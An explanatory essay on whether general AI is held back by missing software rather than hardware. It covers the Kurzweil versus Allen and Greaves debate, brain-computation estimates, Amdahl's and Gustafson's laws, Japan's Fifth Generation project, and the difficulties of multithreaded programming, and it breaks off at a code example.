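# Whether AI research has the software that general intelligence needs, and whether its arrival can be dated

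## The claim that software, not hardware, is what is missing

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the ability of a computer system to do nearly all the mental work that people can do. There is no agreed test for when it has arrived. Some forecasters predict when it will arrive from the growth of computing power, which they can measure. Their critics answer that faster computers will not help, because nobody has the right program to run. Many of them also argue that nobody can say when that program will come, because nobody has discovered it yet.

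Predicted dates for general intelligence vary with how it is defined. Ray Kurzweil, the American inventor and futurist whose forecasts provoked much of the argument, expects human-level machines in 2029. "Human-level" could mean able to do the mental work of an ordinary person, or able to match the best surgeon, concert pianist and mathematician all at once. Kurzweil gives 2045 as the date of a different event, the "singularity", when machines would far exceed human intelligence and the future would become impossible to foresee. Arguments about one date often turn into arguments about the other.

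### Allen and Greaves against Kurzweil

In October 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves disputed the 2045 date in *Technology Review*. In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), they allowed that a singularity might happen one day but thought it "a very long time coming". Their main complaint concerned software. To reach a singularity, they wrote, it "isn't enough to just run today's software faster" (reprinted in the blog post *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen*, 2011). Someone has to write more capable programs, which they thought required a scientific understanding of human cognition that researchers had barely begun to acquire. They expected that understanding to come slowly because, as scientists go deeper into a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge and their theories become more complicated. Allen and Greaves called this the complexity brake.

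AI Impacts, a research group that studies forecasts of AI, later summarized the argument in *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* (2015). In its summary, people could get the software by understanding the brain in detail, duplicating a brain, or building something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves expected none of these by 2045. They argued that brain science advances irregularly and is slowed by the complexity brake, and that duplicating a brain requires knowing how its parts behave as well as having a good scan. AI research seemed to them far from producing an equivalent and not to be improving exponentially.

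AI Impacts judged the conclusion unsettled. Allen and Greaves offered qualitative impressions that progress was slow, but even slow progress over a long distance can finish before a given year. Determining whether it will would require comparable measures of progress in brain science and in AI. The reconstruction also slightly changes Allen and Greaves's claim, from denying a singularity by 2045 to denying human-level AI by then, which is a bolder claim.

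The weakest part of Allen and Greaves's argument is probably the claim that building the software requires understanding cognition first. Cannon (2011) objected within days, in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, that scanning lets people model and simulate systems they do not understand. Allen and Greaves had an answer for brains, since a scan does not show how the scanned parts behave, but a weaker one for programs that learn. Whatever the large language models of the 2020s still lack, developers built them by training them on text, without a finished theory of cognition.

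Kurzweil (2011) replied in the same magazine with *Kurzweil Responds*. He said he had written his 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, to answer criticisms including "software is stuck in the mud", and complained that Allen and Greaves cited only his 2001 essay, *The Law of Accelerating Returns*. In that essay, he argues that technological change advances at least exponentially because better methods help people make the next ones.

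Allen and Greaves had said that such "laws" work until they don't. Kurzweil answered with a comparison to thermodynamics. Nobody can predict the path of one particle in a gas, yet the gas as a whole behaves predictably, and he argued that single projects are likewise unpredictable while the price-performance of computing follows a steady course. This is a fair defence of the hardware trend, but it is weaker for software if general intelligence depends on one discovery, or three. A gas law averages over an enormous number of particles, and a few discoveries are too few to average over. If general intelligence comes instead from thousands of small improvements, the comparison could hold for software too. Much of the disagreement over dates depends on which of these is true, and the 2011 exchange does not settle it.

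Kurzweil used the genome to argue against the complexity brake. The brain has on the order of 100 trillion connections, but by his count the genome that specifies it holds only tens of millions of bytes of design information, so the design must be highly repetitive. As an example, he pointed to about a billion pattern-recognising mechanisms in the cortex, the brain's outer layer. The argument limits how much there is to know, but it does not show that the knowledge is easy to find, because a short program can be as hard to discover as a long one. Kurzweil also granted that experience and learning add significantly to what the genome supplies. He planned to learn how types of neuron and functional modules work and borrow methods from them for AI, rather than blindly simulate a whole brain. In his view, AI had made much of its progress without such help.

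A year later, in *How to Create a Mind*, Kurzweil attributed the objection to "scientist's pessimism". As Big Think summarises him, researchers absorbed in the next set of problems cannot picture the technology ten generations later. That may explain why experts are pessimistic, but it is not evidence that they are wrong.

In *One Half an Argument*, on the website Edge, Kurzweil had earlier estimated that the productivity of software development doubles about every six years, while the price-performance of processors doubles about every year. Over thirty years, the period in which he expected detailed models of all the brain's regions, software productivity would grow by a factor of 32 and processor price-performance by a factor of about a billion. By his own figures, software lags far behind hardware, and he agreed in the same essay that sufficient hardware is "necessary but not sufficient".

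His evidence for the six-year doubling came from his own career, in which teams of three or four people did in a few months what a dozen or more had needed a year or longer to do 25 years before. If "a few months" means four, labour productivity rose about tenfold, while doubling every six years would give about eighteen-fold, so the estimate is rough but not unreasonable. He also compared speech recognition packages. In 1985, $5,000 bought a 1,000-word vocabulary, and by the time of the essay $50 bought 100,000 words. But the later package ran on much faster machines, so the comparison doesn't separate software improvements from hardware improvements. A larger problem is that productivity measures how quickly people write programs they already know how to design. Allen and Greaves were talking about a program that nobody knows how to design, and a team that works 32 times faster might still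 not find it.

### Whether thinking can be spread over many processors

The roboticist Hans Moravec held nearly the opposite of Allen and Greaves's view. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) argued that AI performance tends to improve at the pace at which researchers get faster machines. To estimate the speed a human mind requires, he compared the retina with computer vision programs that do a similar job, and estimated that matching the retina would take about 1 billion instructions per second. The brain is some 100,000 times larger, so Moravec (1998) estimated in *Power and Presence* that matching the whole brain would take about 100 trillion (10^14) instructions per second.

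Others got very different numbers. J. Storrs Hall, author of the book *Beyond AI*, collected three in an essay for the Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology and other emerging technologies. The institute's figure for human equivalent processing power (*HEPP*) assumes up to 10^11 neurons, each with up to 10^4 connections and firing up to 100 times a second, which gives 10^17 operations a second. Hall lowers this to 10^16 because the brain does not run at full capacity, and he attaches Kurzweil's name to the result, which is the processing power needed to imitate the brain neuron by neuron. He assigns Moravec 10^13.5, for reproducing the brain's functions by methods that need less computation. He assigns the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky 10^11, about what a good desktop computer then delivered, because Minsky insisted that existing machines were already enough. The highest estimate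 is 100,000 times the lowest. Because the estimates varied so widely, nobody could say in 2009 whether AI was short of hardware or had been short only of software for years.

Hall had expected a $1,000 machine at Moravec's level around 2020. By 2009, a graphics chip (GPU), which applies the same operation to thousands of numbers at once, could do about two trillion operations a second and cost about $500. Roughly sixteen of them, for about $8,000, would reach Moravec's figure. But a program that can do only one thing at a time would leave most of such a machine idle, because the machine's power comes from doing many things at once.

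*HEPP: serial or parallel?*, which the Foresight Institute's May 2009 newsletter lists among posts by Hall and his colleague Christine Peterson, considers whether intelligence is a serial or a parallel task. Computation is parallel when steps can run at the same time because none needs another's result, and serial when each step needs the result of the one before. If intelligence is strongly serial, the essay argues, having many processors won't help much; if it is parallel, the hardware for AI is more or less here. The writer bets on parallel, mainly because the brain seems to work by matching enormous numbers of patterns at once. Vision and geometric thinking also suit graphics chips, which engineers designed for that kind of arithmetic. Search, as in chess programs, splits into branches that separate processors can explore, and the statistics in modern AI came from scientific computing,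 which already ran in parallel. The writer, an optimist about AI, agrees with Minsky that the hardware has arrived and the remaining work is on the software, which sceptics also say is missing.

Hall's figures can be used to check the argument from the brain. If neurons fire at most 100 times a second, and a person recognises a face in half a second, then no more than about fifty firings can follow one another in that time. The brain therefore recognises a face in a few dozen successive steps, with many neurons working in parallel at each step. A computation's depth is the length of its longest chain of dependent steps, however many processors are available. Face recognition is shallow in this sense, but an hour of work on a mathematical proof leaves room for 360,000 successive firings, and the brain's parallelism does not show that such work could be done in fewer.

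Depth also depends on the method. Adding 1,024 numbers one after another takes 1,023 dependent steps. Adding them in pairs, then adding the pairs' sums in pairs, and so on, still takes 1,023 additions, but the chain is only ten steps long. Here better software turns a serial job into a parallel one. But for some jobs nobody knows how to do this, and for some it may be impossible. In *Moore's Law is not dead. It's merely pining for the fjords*, a commentator on Nvidia's case for parallel chips argued that many tasks are inherently serial, so rewriting the program will not help.

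### Amdahl's law and Gustafson's law

A rule named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl fixes the price of the serial part. Pountain (2012), a computing columnist, rated it far closer to a law of physics than Moore's law, the trend by which chips hold ever more transistors. Suppose a job takes one unit of time on one processor and a fraction *s* of that time goes on serial work. With *N* processors the serial part takes as long as before and the rest shrinks to (1 − *s*)/*N*. The speed-up is therefore

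1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*N*).

If 5 hours of a 100-hour job are serial, a thousand processors can cut the other 95 hours to under six minutes, but the whole job still takes 5.095 hours, a speed-up of about 19.6. Even with unlimited processors, the speed-up could not exceed 20, because the 5 serial hours would remain.

The computer scientist John Gustafson pointed out that people who buy a bigger machine usually give it a bigger job, so he fixed the running time and let the work grow. Suppose a thousand processors run for an hour, with 3 minutes (5%) on serial work and 57 minutes with every processor busy. One processor would need 3 minutes plus 57,000 minutes, or about 950 hours, to do the same work. For *N* processors that spend a fraction *s* of the running time on serial work, the scaled speed-up is *N* − *s*(*N* − 1), or about 950 in this example.

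| Processors | Speed-up, job of fixed size (Amdahl, 5% serial) | Scaled speed-up, job grows with machine (Gustafson, 5% serial) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 9.6 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 95 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 950 |
| 10,000 | 20.0 | 9,500 |

The two laws are consistent. Amdahl's 5% is the serial part's share of the running time on one processor, while Gustafson's is its share on the large machine. The serial part of Gustafson's bigger job would take only about 0.005% of the time on a single processor, and putting that figure into Amdahl's formula gives 950 again.

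How much parallel hardware helps AI depends on what kind of job thinking is. Training a larger neural network on more data resembles Gustafson's case, as long as the extra work is parallel. Answering one hard question sooner is Amdahl's case when each step of the reasoning depends on the one before. A proponent of parallel AI and a sceptic can both have the arithmetic right but be thinking of different kinds of work.

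### The four premises

Put together, these arguments make a longer one than Allen and Greaves offered. It has four premises:

1. Speed alone does not suffice for general intelligence.
2. Hardware now grows mainly by adding processors, not by making each one faster.
3. Nobody knows how to make so many processors work together on general intelligence.
4. Nobody can forecast the date of a discovery that nobody has made.

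Kurzweil conceded in his Edge essay that faster hardware is not enough, so the sides disagree less on this point than the tone of the 2011 debate suggests. The point is also easy to overstate, because researchers may still need faster hardware to find the missing software, which is roughly Moravec's position. Hall thought that scarce computing power had pushed early AI towards methods that ran quickly on serial machines, and if so, the lack of hardware helped cause the lack of software.

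The shift to more processors is the least controversial. According to *RISC daddy conjures Moore's Lawless parallel universe*, a report on a talk by the computer architect David Patterson, the industry still expected in 2005 that chips would run well above 20 GHz by 2013. Instead, they stayed at around 3 GHz and gained more cores, or processors on one chip. The programmer Herb Sutter concluded in *Welcome to the Jungle* that mainstream hardware is no longer a single-processor machine and never will be again.

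There is strong evidence that nobody knows how to use all these processors for ordinary programming, but little evidence that the same is true for intelligence. Patterson and his colleagues at Berkeley met for two years to discuss parallel computing and concluded that the industry's approach was likely to fail without a new solution for hardware and software. Bill Dally of Nvidia, which makes graphics chips, had a stake in parallel computing succeeding, but Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia* reports that he too conceded that forty years of serial programming habits would be hard to change and that trained parallel programmers were scarce. These people were worried about existing software, and the difficulty of dividing a word processor over a thousand cores is little evidence about whether a mind could be divided that way.

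Allen and Greaves wrote that major breakthroughs "don't arrive when predicted", and the history of science supports this. But in the same article they predicted that the singularity was a very long way off. If breakthroughs come irregularly, the singularity could arrive early or late, so irregularity alone is not a reason to be confident that it is distant.

The premises are independent. If the missing program would run well on one processor, the difficulty of programming parallel machines would be irrelevant, but the program's arrival would be just as hard to forecast. And someone could solve parallel programming completely without learning what to program.

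### Three meanings of "software"

People who say that the software is missing mean at least three things by "software". Some mean tools for parallel programming, which are the languages, compilers and libraries that programmers use to divide a task among processors. Programmers often divide the task into threads, which are sequences of instructions that the computer runs alongside one another. Keeping threads from interfering with one another is notoriously hard. Patterson and Dally were talking about tools of this kind.

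Others use "software" to mean learning methods, which let a program acquire abilities from data instead of written instructions. Kurzweil worked with such methods and remarked that they can produce behaviour their designer did not predict, so a programmer might build a capable system without first understanding cognition. Progress in these methods can be partly measured by how much computing power an improvement saves. Epoch AI's *How Fast Can Algorithms Advance Capabilities* estimates this saving by training a small language model with and without particular improvements.

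The third thing is the harness, the ordinary software that calls a trained model repeatedly and manages its memory and tools. It hardly came up in the debates of 2009 and 2011, when there was no general-purpose model to build one around. A harness can change what a system accomplishes even when the model stays the same, so a test of the whole system may not show whether a change in results came from the harness or the model.

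The 2011 exchange between Kurzweil and Allen and Greaves settled little, partly because each side gave a plausible account of a different aspect of software. Kurzweil's six-year doubling is mostly about programmers and their tools, while Allen and Greaves's complexity brake is about the knowledge needed for a thinking program.

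## Japan's Fifth Generation project, 1982–1993

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) paid for an attempt to produce tools for programming parallel machines and AI programs to run on them. The ministry called the planned machines the fifth generation of computers, after generations that used vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits and very large-scale integrated chips. In 1982 it set up a research centre in Tokyo, the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT), which borrowed young engineers from Japanese computer makers.

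The plan called for a prototype with a thousand processors that could make between 100 million and 1 billion logical inferences per second (LIPS), where one inference is roughly one application of a rule. Koichi Furukawa, one of the project's researchers, put the budget at about 54 billion yen over eleven years, one year more than planned, according to Kahaner (1993), *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary*. Ishikawa (1993), *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, gives 54.15 billion yen, or about $417 million, and a staff of around 100 young engineers.

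John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, visited ICOT early on and described the visit in *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (1983). The book under review warned Americans that they would fall behind Japan. McCarthy called parallel logic machines a "straightforward engineering task" and expected that part of the project to succeed. He was more doubtful about common sense, which he thought required "fundamental scientific discoveries that cannot be scheduled in advance". He asked who at ICOT was working on common sense and was told that nobody was.

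### Programming in logic

In most programming languages, the programmer lists steps for the computer to carry out. In logic programming, the programmer states facts and rules, and the computer looks for a proof of whatever the user asks. ICOT began with Prolog, the best-known language of this kind. A very small Prolog program might describe a family:

```
parent(taro, ken).
parent(taro, hana).
parent(hana, yuki).
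grandparent(X, Z) :- parent(X, Y), parent(Y, Z).
?- grandparent(taro, Who).
```

The first three lines are facts. The fourth is the rule that X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of some Y and Y is a parent of Z. The last line is a query for Taro's grandchildren. Prolog tries Ken first, finds no children for him, goes back, tries Hana and returns "Yuki".

The logic does not require Prolog to try Ken before Hana, so two processors could check them at the same time. Logic programmers call this or-parallelism, because either branch may lead to an answer. And-parallelism means working on several conditions of one rule at once. It is harder in this example because both conditions contain Y, so the processors have to give Y the same value.

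In *Parallelism in Logic Programming* (1989), Kazunori Ueda compared two ways to exploit parallelism. A system can look for the parallelism in an ordinary logic program, or programmers can use a new language to describe processes and the communication between them. ICOT chose a new language after an internal controversy in 1983 and 1984. According to Furukawa, it did so because Prolog had no notion of concurrency, meaning several activities that go on at once and interact. In 1985, Ueda designed a simple language called Guarded Horn Clauses, which ICOT developed into KL1, the project's main language.

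In KL1, processes communicate through shared variables. A process that needs a value waits until another process supplies it, so the programmer does not have to write locks to synchronize them. Programmers still had some parallel work to do by hand, and KL1 let them specify which processor should run a process and which processes should have priority (Ueda 1999, *Concurrent Logic/Constraint Programming*).

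KL1 also had "committed choice". Each rule has a guard, a test that must succeed before the rule can apply. According to *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (2022), the system executes only the first rule whose guard succeeds and drops the alternatives. Written in this style, the family program could commit to Ken as Taro's child, find no grandchildren and fail, even though Yuki is Taro's grandchild. Prolog would go back and try Hana. Committed choice therefore gives up completeness, the guarantee of finding every answer that follows from the facts and rules.

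Ueda thinks it "too superficial" to describe committed choice only as a loss. A program that deals with the outside world has to make choices it cannot undo, like a receptionist who serves whoever seems to have come first. He also found that very few parts of real programs made such choices. KL1 still allowed search, and by 1986 a compiler could turn Prolog programs into Guarded Horn Clauses programs that searched exhaustively. But Ueda concedes that combining search with quick responses to events was one of the most difficult problems in the field, and many AI programs of the time depended on search.

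Carl Hewitt, a computer scientist who worked on concurrency, thought there was a deeper problem. In *Middle History of Logic Programming* (2009), he used mathematical models of concurrency to argue that computation in general cannot be reduced to logical deduction. The Swedish logic programmer Sten-Åke Tärnlund, one of the project's outside evaluators in 1992, agreed in *FGCS Project Evaluation Report* that languages like KL1 depart from the declarative idea of logic programming, but argued that people could still restate their solutions in logic.

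### The parallel inference machines

ICOT designed five models of its Parallel Inference Machine (PIM), with special hardware for running KL1. Nitta and Wong's *The Role of Massive Parallelism in Parallel Inference Applications* puts their combined total at about 1,000 processors. The plan had been to put 1,000 in one prototype, but the full-size version of PIM/p, one of the five models, had 512.

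Reports of the machines' speed range from 100 million to 250 million logical inferences per second (LIPS). Tärnlund gave about 100 million and said the project had exceeded its target, though he warned that these "may not quite be the original LIPS". *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* (1992), by a second evaluator, Bibel, also credited the project with reaching 100 million. *The Japanese National Fifth Generation Project* (1993), an evaluation by Feigenbaum and Howard Shrobe, gave 150 million. Feigenbaum was a Stanford AI researcher and co-author of the book that McCarthy reviewed.

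ICOT itself gave the highest figure in *What is PIM?*, about 250 million reductions per second for a PIM/p with 512 processors. A reduction replaces one goal with the conditions of a rule, which is close to an inference but not necessarily counted the same way. ICOT seems to have multiplied the speed of a single processor, 300,000 to 600,000 reductions per second, by 512. That gives 154 million to 307 million for the whole machine, so the same calculation could have produced both the 150 million and 250 million figures.

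If so, 250 million is a peak speed, reached only when no processor waits for another. It also comes from "append", a tiny program that joins two lists. *The Evaluation of Parallel Inference Machines* (Kumon and Hatazawa, 1994) compared ways of running KL1, and the comparison came out quite differently with another small program than with append. All the estimates still reach the lower end of the target range, but none comes near the upper end of 1 billion.

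### What the applications did

ICOT's researchers wrote programs for chip design, protein analysis, legal reasoning and the board game Go. The legal reasoning program, HELIC-II, applied the rules of a statute and looked for similar old cases. Each old case could be compared with the new one independently, so these comparisons were easy to split among processors. On 64 processors, Nitta and Wong measured a speed-up of more than 50-fold in one stage, which matched arguments from old cases to the new one. The speed-up was linear when there were about as many processors as old cases.

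The Go program, GOG, was harder to divide up. One processor managed the game and chose each move, while the others worked on local problems such as whether the opponent could capture a group of stones. With 16 processors, it ran between 5.1 and 7.5 times faster than with one. If serial work alone explains the lowest result, about 14% of that job was serial, and by Amdahl's law adding more processors could never have made that job run more than about seven times faster than on one.

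A sequential version of GOG won two games and lost three in a tournament of Go programs. Nitta and Wong took this as a sign that it was among the best such programs, though it was still considerably weaker than an average human player. They calculated that looking seven moves ahead takes 10 million times as much effort in Go as in chess. Their figures of around 150 possible moves per turn in Go and 30 in chess give a ratio of only about 78,000, but even that was far more than a thousand processors could make up. They also suggested that the problem might be the lack of a good way to represent what a human player sees on the board, rather than speed.

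ICOT's theorem prover, MGTP, did better. Ueda records that it solved an open problem in 1992 and that the work won an award at an international AI conference the next year. The result was limited to a narrow area of mathematics.

Feigenbaum and Shrobe reported that no application got beyond a demonstration. They thought the computer manufacturers became disenchanted because customers saw no stream of useful applications and because the project used only a language outside the mainstream. Kazuhiro Fuchi, who led ICOT, had never promised quick products. He told Creative Computing (1984) that the project's purpose was basic technology and that companies could pursue short-term benefits on their own. Bibel likewise thought it shortsighted to complain that ICOT tested its approach on applications too late, since it first had to finish the machines and their basic software.

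Another obstacle was that almost nobody outside the project could run its programs properly. ICOT gave its software away, but the large KL1 programs needed its special machines. In a follow-on project from 1993, ICOT researchers wrote KLIC, which translates KL1 into the widely used language C and runs on ordinary Unix computers. Fujise, Chikayama and colleagues (1994) reported in *KLIC* that it ran with "reasonable efficiency" on a single processor. ICOT claimed in its catalogue entry for *KLIC version 1* that it could efficiently run programs that had once needed special hardware.

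KLIC worked less well across many ordinary processors. Kumon and Hatazawa found that its speed across separate machines depended entirely on PVM, the standard software it used to send messages. Chikayama and Fujise (1998), in *You will never look back to my calls*, complained that many operating systems, including some for parallel computers, suited only jobs with a predictable amount of work and did badly when work had to move between processors during the run. Tärnlund had suggested in 1992 that ICOT could have obtained several of its results with more commercial hardware. KLIC partly supports his view, at least for programs that did not constantly need to move work between processors.

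KLIC removed the need for special hardware, but few people took up the language. In 1999, Ueda counted only two groups actively working on this family of languages and their implementation. He blamed non-technical problems such as misleading names, a shortage of textbooks and poor communication with neighbouring fields. The Israeli computer scientist Ehud Shapiro, whose work had helped turn ICOT away from Prolog, was still developing a concurrent logic language for AI decades later, as *GLP* (2026) shows. The project may have had more influence through the people it trained. According to The New York Times' *'Fifth Generation' Became Japan's Lost Generation* (1992), it taught advanced computer science to hundreds and perhaps thousands of engineers.

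### American machines and parallel expert systems

In 1983, the US Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, began its own programme, the Strategic Computing Initiative. It tied research on parallel machines and AI to military applications such as a driverless vehicle. McCarthy's review of the same year warned against any American project on the model of the Apollo moon landings. He argued that Apollo's planners could plan the whole project in advance because they did not depend on new scientific discoveries, whereas AI researchers did.

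The best-known American parallel machine of the period was the Connection Machine. All its processors carried out the same instruction at the same time, each on its own data, whereas each processor in a PIM could follow its own instructions. Tärnlund thought this made the Connection Machine more specialised, and that its network was harder to extend. His judgment was reasonable for the irregular logic programs he had in mind, but the graphics chips that later trained neural networks work more like the Connection Machine than the PIM.

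DARPA also funded a five-year study at Stanford of how much parallel hardware could speed up expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. *Expert Systems on Multiprocessor Architectures* (Feigenbaum, Engelmore and colleagues, 1991) describes two frameworks built around a "blackboard", a shared store where groups of rules post and read partial conclusions. Cage let rules run in parallel but kept central control, and it gained little speed. Poligon removed the central controller and attached rules directly to items on the blackboard, so that changing an item triggered its rules on other processors. This gave significant speed-ups, but with so many processes changing shared data, the system was unlikely to reach a coherent answer, so the researchers had to give each item its own goals and a way to judge proposed changes.

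Across all their experiments, Feigenbaum and colleagues readily achieved speed-ups of about tenfold, though these took significant programming work. Hundredfold speed-ups were very difficult for a single problem but possible for many similar ones, such as tracking many aircraft instead of one. None of the methods they tried achieved a thousandfold speed-up.

All these results come from a simulated machine, and the simulation left out delays such as memory clean-up. The researchers also tried to speed up the simulator by spreading it over several real computers, but they gained no speed because messages between the computers were slow and the simulator had to keep stopping to put events in order.

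### Parallel programming and intelligence as separate problems

ICOT did not achieve general intelligence, but it may have largely solved parallel programming for its own language, which would suggest that the two problems are separate. Bibel provides the best support for the claim about parallel programming. Many of ICOT's programs were originally sequential, and a number of the parallel versions achieved nearly linear speed-ups. Bibel knew of no other project that had produced so much parallel software. He also claimed that logic makes software production faster by orders of magnitude, but he based this on general experience, not on a comparison with a second team writing the same programs in an ordinary language.

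"Largely solved" is a fair description for hundreds of processors and for work that splits into many independent pieces. KL1 could not make other work split well, as the Go program showed. In *Achievements of the FGCS Project*, ICOT claimed that its operating system, PIMOS, was basically applicable to systems with up to a million processors, far more than its machines had.

The second part of the argument is weaker, because ICOT was not really trying to build general intelligence. Ueda's (2018) retrospective, *Logic/Constraint Programming and Concurrency*, described the project's technical goal as technology for processing knowledge on parallel computers. Ueda had written earlier that languages like KL1 were connected mainly to concurrency, while most other branches of logic programming had some connection to AI. By this standard the project achieved much of its goal. It is still some evidence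 that the problems are separate, since users of a language that made parallel programming easier still had to work out how to represent a Go position, let alone common sense. Nitta and Wong themselves wanted massive parallelism mostly for low-level matching and search, with logical inference in control.

The project's failure to produce general intelligence also cannot show that only software was missing, because by both Moravec's and Minsky's estimates even a perfect program would have lacked sufficient hardware. *What is PIM?* equates 250 million reductions per second with about 3.6 billion ordinary instructions per second. Moravec's estimate for matching the human brain, 100 trillion, is nearly 28,000 times higher, and Minsky's much lower figure, 100 billion, is still 28 times higher.

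## Multicore processors after 2005 and the difficulty of programming with threads

Most programmers of the 1980s and 1990s could ignore parallel machines because ordinary processors kept getting faster. A program written for a 500 MHz chip ran faster on a 1 GHz chip without being rewritten. Sutter (2005) wrote in *The Free Lunch Is Over* that these automatic speedups had ended around the beginning of 2003.

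Intel reached 2 GHz in August 2001. If the earlier trend had continued, it would have been selling 10 GHz chips by early 2005. Instead it was selling 3.4 GHz chips, and it had abandoned its plans for 4 GHz in autumn 2004. Sutter attributed the slowdown to heat, power consumption and leaking current.

The power a chip uses for switching is roughly proportional to its frequency times the square of its voltage, and a higher frequency usually needs a higher voltage. For decades, engineers lowered the voltage whenever they shrank the transistors, which kept the heat under control. By the early 2000s, they could not lower it much further because the transistors would have leaked too much current when switched off.

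Multiple slower cores can do more work than one fast core on the same power. If an engineer cuts a core's frequency and voltage by 20% each, its switching power falls to 0.8³, or about 51%, of the original. Two such cores therefore use about as much power as the original one, and together they can do 60% more work if the work can be divided between them.

Patterson and his Berkeley colleagues described two further obstacles in *The Landscape of Parallel Computing Research* (2006). Memory had become slow relative to processors. Sutter estimated that fetching data from main memory took 10 to 50 times as long as fetching it from the small memory on the chip. Chip designers were also running out of ways to find instructions in a serial program that could safely run at the same time. The performance of a single processor had doubled every 18 months from 1986 to 2002. By 2006 it was a third of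 what that trend would have produced, and the Berkeley group thought the next doubling might take five years.

*The Landscape of Parallel Computing Research* predicted that the industry's approach, adding cores while keeping much the same style of programming, would work for perhaps two to eight processors but bring diminishing returns at 16 and 32. Sutter noted that a single-threaded program could use at most a hundredth of the processing power of the 100-core chips Intel was then talking about.

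Sutter's version of an old joke also illustrates the difference between Amdahl's law and Gustafson's: nine women cannot make a baby in one month, but can make nine babies in nine months.

### Races and interleavings

Threads in one program normally share memory, so one thread can change a number while another is using it. Suppose a website counts its visitors, the counter stands at 7, and two threads each try to add a visitor. Adding one takes three steps: read the counter, compute the new value and write it back. The steps might happen in this order:

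| Step | Thread A | Thread B | Counter in memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | reads 7 | | 7 |
| 2 | | reads 7 | 7 |
| 3 | computes 8 | | 7 |
| 4 | | computes 8 | 7 |
| 5 | writes 8 | | 8 |
| 6 | | writes 8 | 8 |

Two visitors arrived, but the counter went up by one. Programmers call this a race, because the result depends on which thread gets there first. The six steps can interleave in 20 ways, and only the two in which one thread finishes before the other starts give the right answer, 9. On a machine with one processor, those two are by far the most common, because the computer runs a thread for much longer than three steps take before switching to another, so the counter could be right for months and then miss a visitor.

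Two threads with *m* and *n* steps can interleave in (*m* + *n*)!/(*m*! *n*!) ways. For ten steps each, that is 184,756. A third thread of ten steps raises the number to about 5.5 trillion. Most of these orderings are harmless, but the programmer has to be sure that all of them are. These counts hold only if each processor carries out its steps in the order the programmer wrote them, and Sutter points out that chips sometimes reorder reads and writes to save time.

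Edward Lee, who taught computer engineering at Berkeley, argued in *The Problem with Threads* (2006) that once threads share memory, programmers no longer have a useful way to define when two programs are equivalent. Two serial programs are equivalent if they stop for the same starting states and reach the same final state from each one. Programmers rely on this whenever they replace a piece of code with a better one. For example, a program that adds 2 to a number is equivalent to one that adds 1 twice, as long as each runs alone. But if another thread reads the number between the two additions, it sees a value that the first program never produces. To know whether the replacement is safe, a programmer has to know about every other thread that might be running.

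### Locks, and a deadlock that took four years to appear

Programmers usually prevent a race with a lock, which only one thread can hold at a time. If each thread must hold the lock while it updates the counter, the 18 bad orderings cannot happen.

Locks cause a different problem, called deadlock. Suppose one thread moves money from Ann's bank account to Ben's, and locks Ann's account first and then Ben's. Another thread moves money from Ben to Ann and takes the locks in the opposite order. If each thread gets its first lock before the other gets its second, both wait forever. A simple rule prevents this: every thread must take the locks in the same order, for example by account number. The rule is hard to follow in a large program. As Lee explains, a function's declaration doesn't specify which locks it takes, so programmers have to read the code of every function they call, and of every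 function those call.

Lee's example is a few lines of Java that store a value and notify a list of listeners when it changes, a pattern he calls very simple and widely used. Without locks, the code can crash if one thread adds a listener while another is going through the list. Putting a lock around everything stops the crash but can cause a deadlock, because a listener may itself be waiting for a lock. Copying the list and notifying the listeners after releasing the lock avoids the deadlock. But then two threads can set the value in one order and notify the listeners in the other, which leaves the listeners with the wrong value.

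Edward Lee's 2006 paper "The Problem with Threads" takes its best evidence from his own research group. The group wrote the core of Ptolemy II, a program for modelling concurrent systems, in early 2000 using Java threads and locks. Concurrency experts reviewed the design and the code. Automatic tests covered 100% of the code and ran every night on a machine with two processors, and many people used the program. It first deadlocked on 26 April 2004. Tests can run every line of a program while covering only a tiny share of the orders in which its threads' steps can occur.

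Lee also predicted that if programmers used threads more heavily, the next generation of computers would become "nearly unusable", but nearly every phone and laptop now has several cores, and they mostly work. This is probably partly because programmers found ways to avoid sharing data between threads, as Lee wanted. He preferred independent processes that send each other messages through queues and wait when a queue is empty. Processes in ICOT's KL1 communicated in a similar way. Lee's explanation for why such languages fail to spread, that programmers will not give up the languages they know, also fits KL1.

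### An argument over whether better tools would help

In an online argument about whether AI would ever take off, a bioinformatics student who no longer believed in the singularity took almost the reverse of Allen and Greaves's position. He thought the software problem was already solved, since people train neural networks instead of writing out their rules, and the small networks of the day seemed to him about as clever as one should expect for their size. He thought the obstacle was hardware. He expected chip makers to reach the limits set by the size of atoms before computers were powerful enough, and he did not expect parallel programming or quantum computing to overcome this without unprecedented breakthroughs.

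Another participant answered that people use parallel machines badly because they lack tools a typical programmer can understand, and that the research languages meant to handle parallelism automatically are among the hardest to learn. The student replied that even perfect software would not give a big enough speed-up.

The deadlock that appeared after four years in Lee's project supports the complaint about tools. It matters less for the student's proposal, because a large neural network mostly repeats the same arithmetic on many numbers, so threads rarely need the same data at the same time. The student didn't say how much speed-up he thought was necessary or possible. He had also argued that nobody can know how hard a problem is before solving it. For example, the proof that five colours are enough for any map takes half a page, while the proof for four takes hundreds. If he was right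 about that, he could not have known that parallel hardware would fall short.

### What programmers solved and what they did not

Programmers learned to use thousands of processors for work that fits certain patterns. Lee gives the example of MapReduce, a library Google used to process huge collections of data. To count the words in a billion web pages, a programmer writes one function that counts the words on a single page and another that adds up the counts for a single word. The library runs the first function on many machines at once, sorts the results by word and runs the second. No page needs the result of another, and the few experts who wrote the library have already dealt with the concurrency, so the programmer never has to use locks.

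Kernels for graphics chips (GPUs) follow another such pattern. A kernel is a short program that does one operation, such as multiplying two matrices, on many numbers at once. Making a kernel fast is still hard, but each thread can usually write to its own part of the result, which rules out many races.

The unsolved problem is to take any serial program and turn it into a parallel one automatically. Three short loops show why this is difficult:

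```
for i = 1 to n:  b[i] = 2 * a[i]
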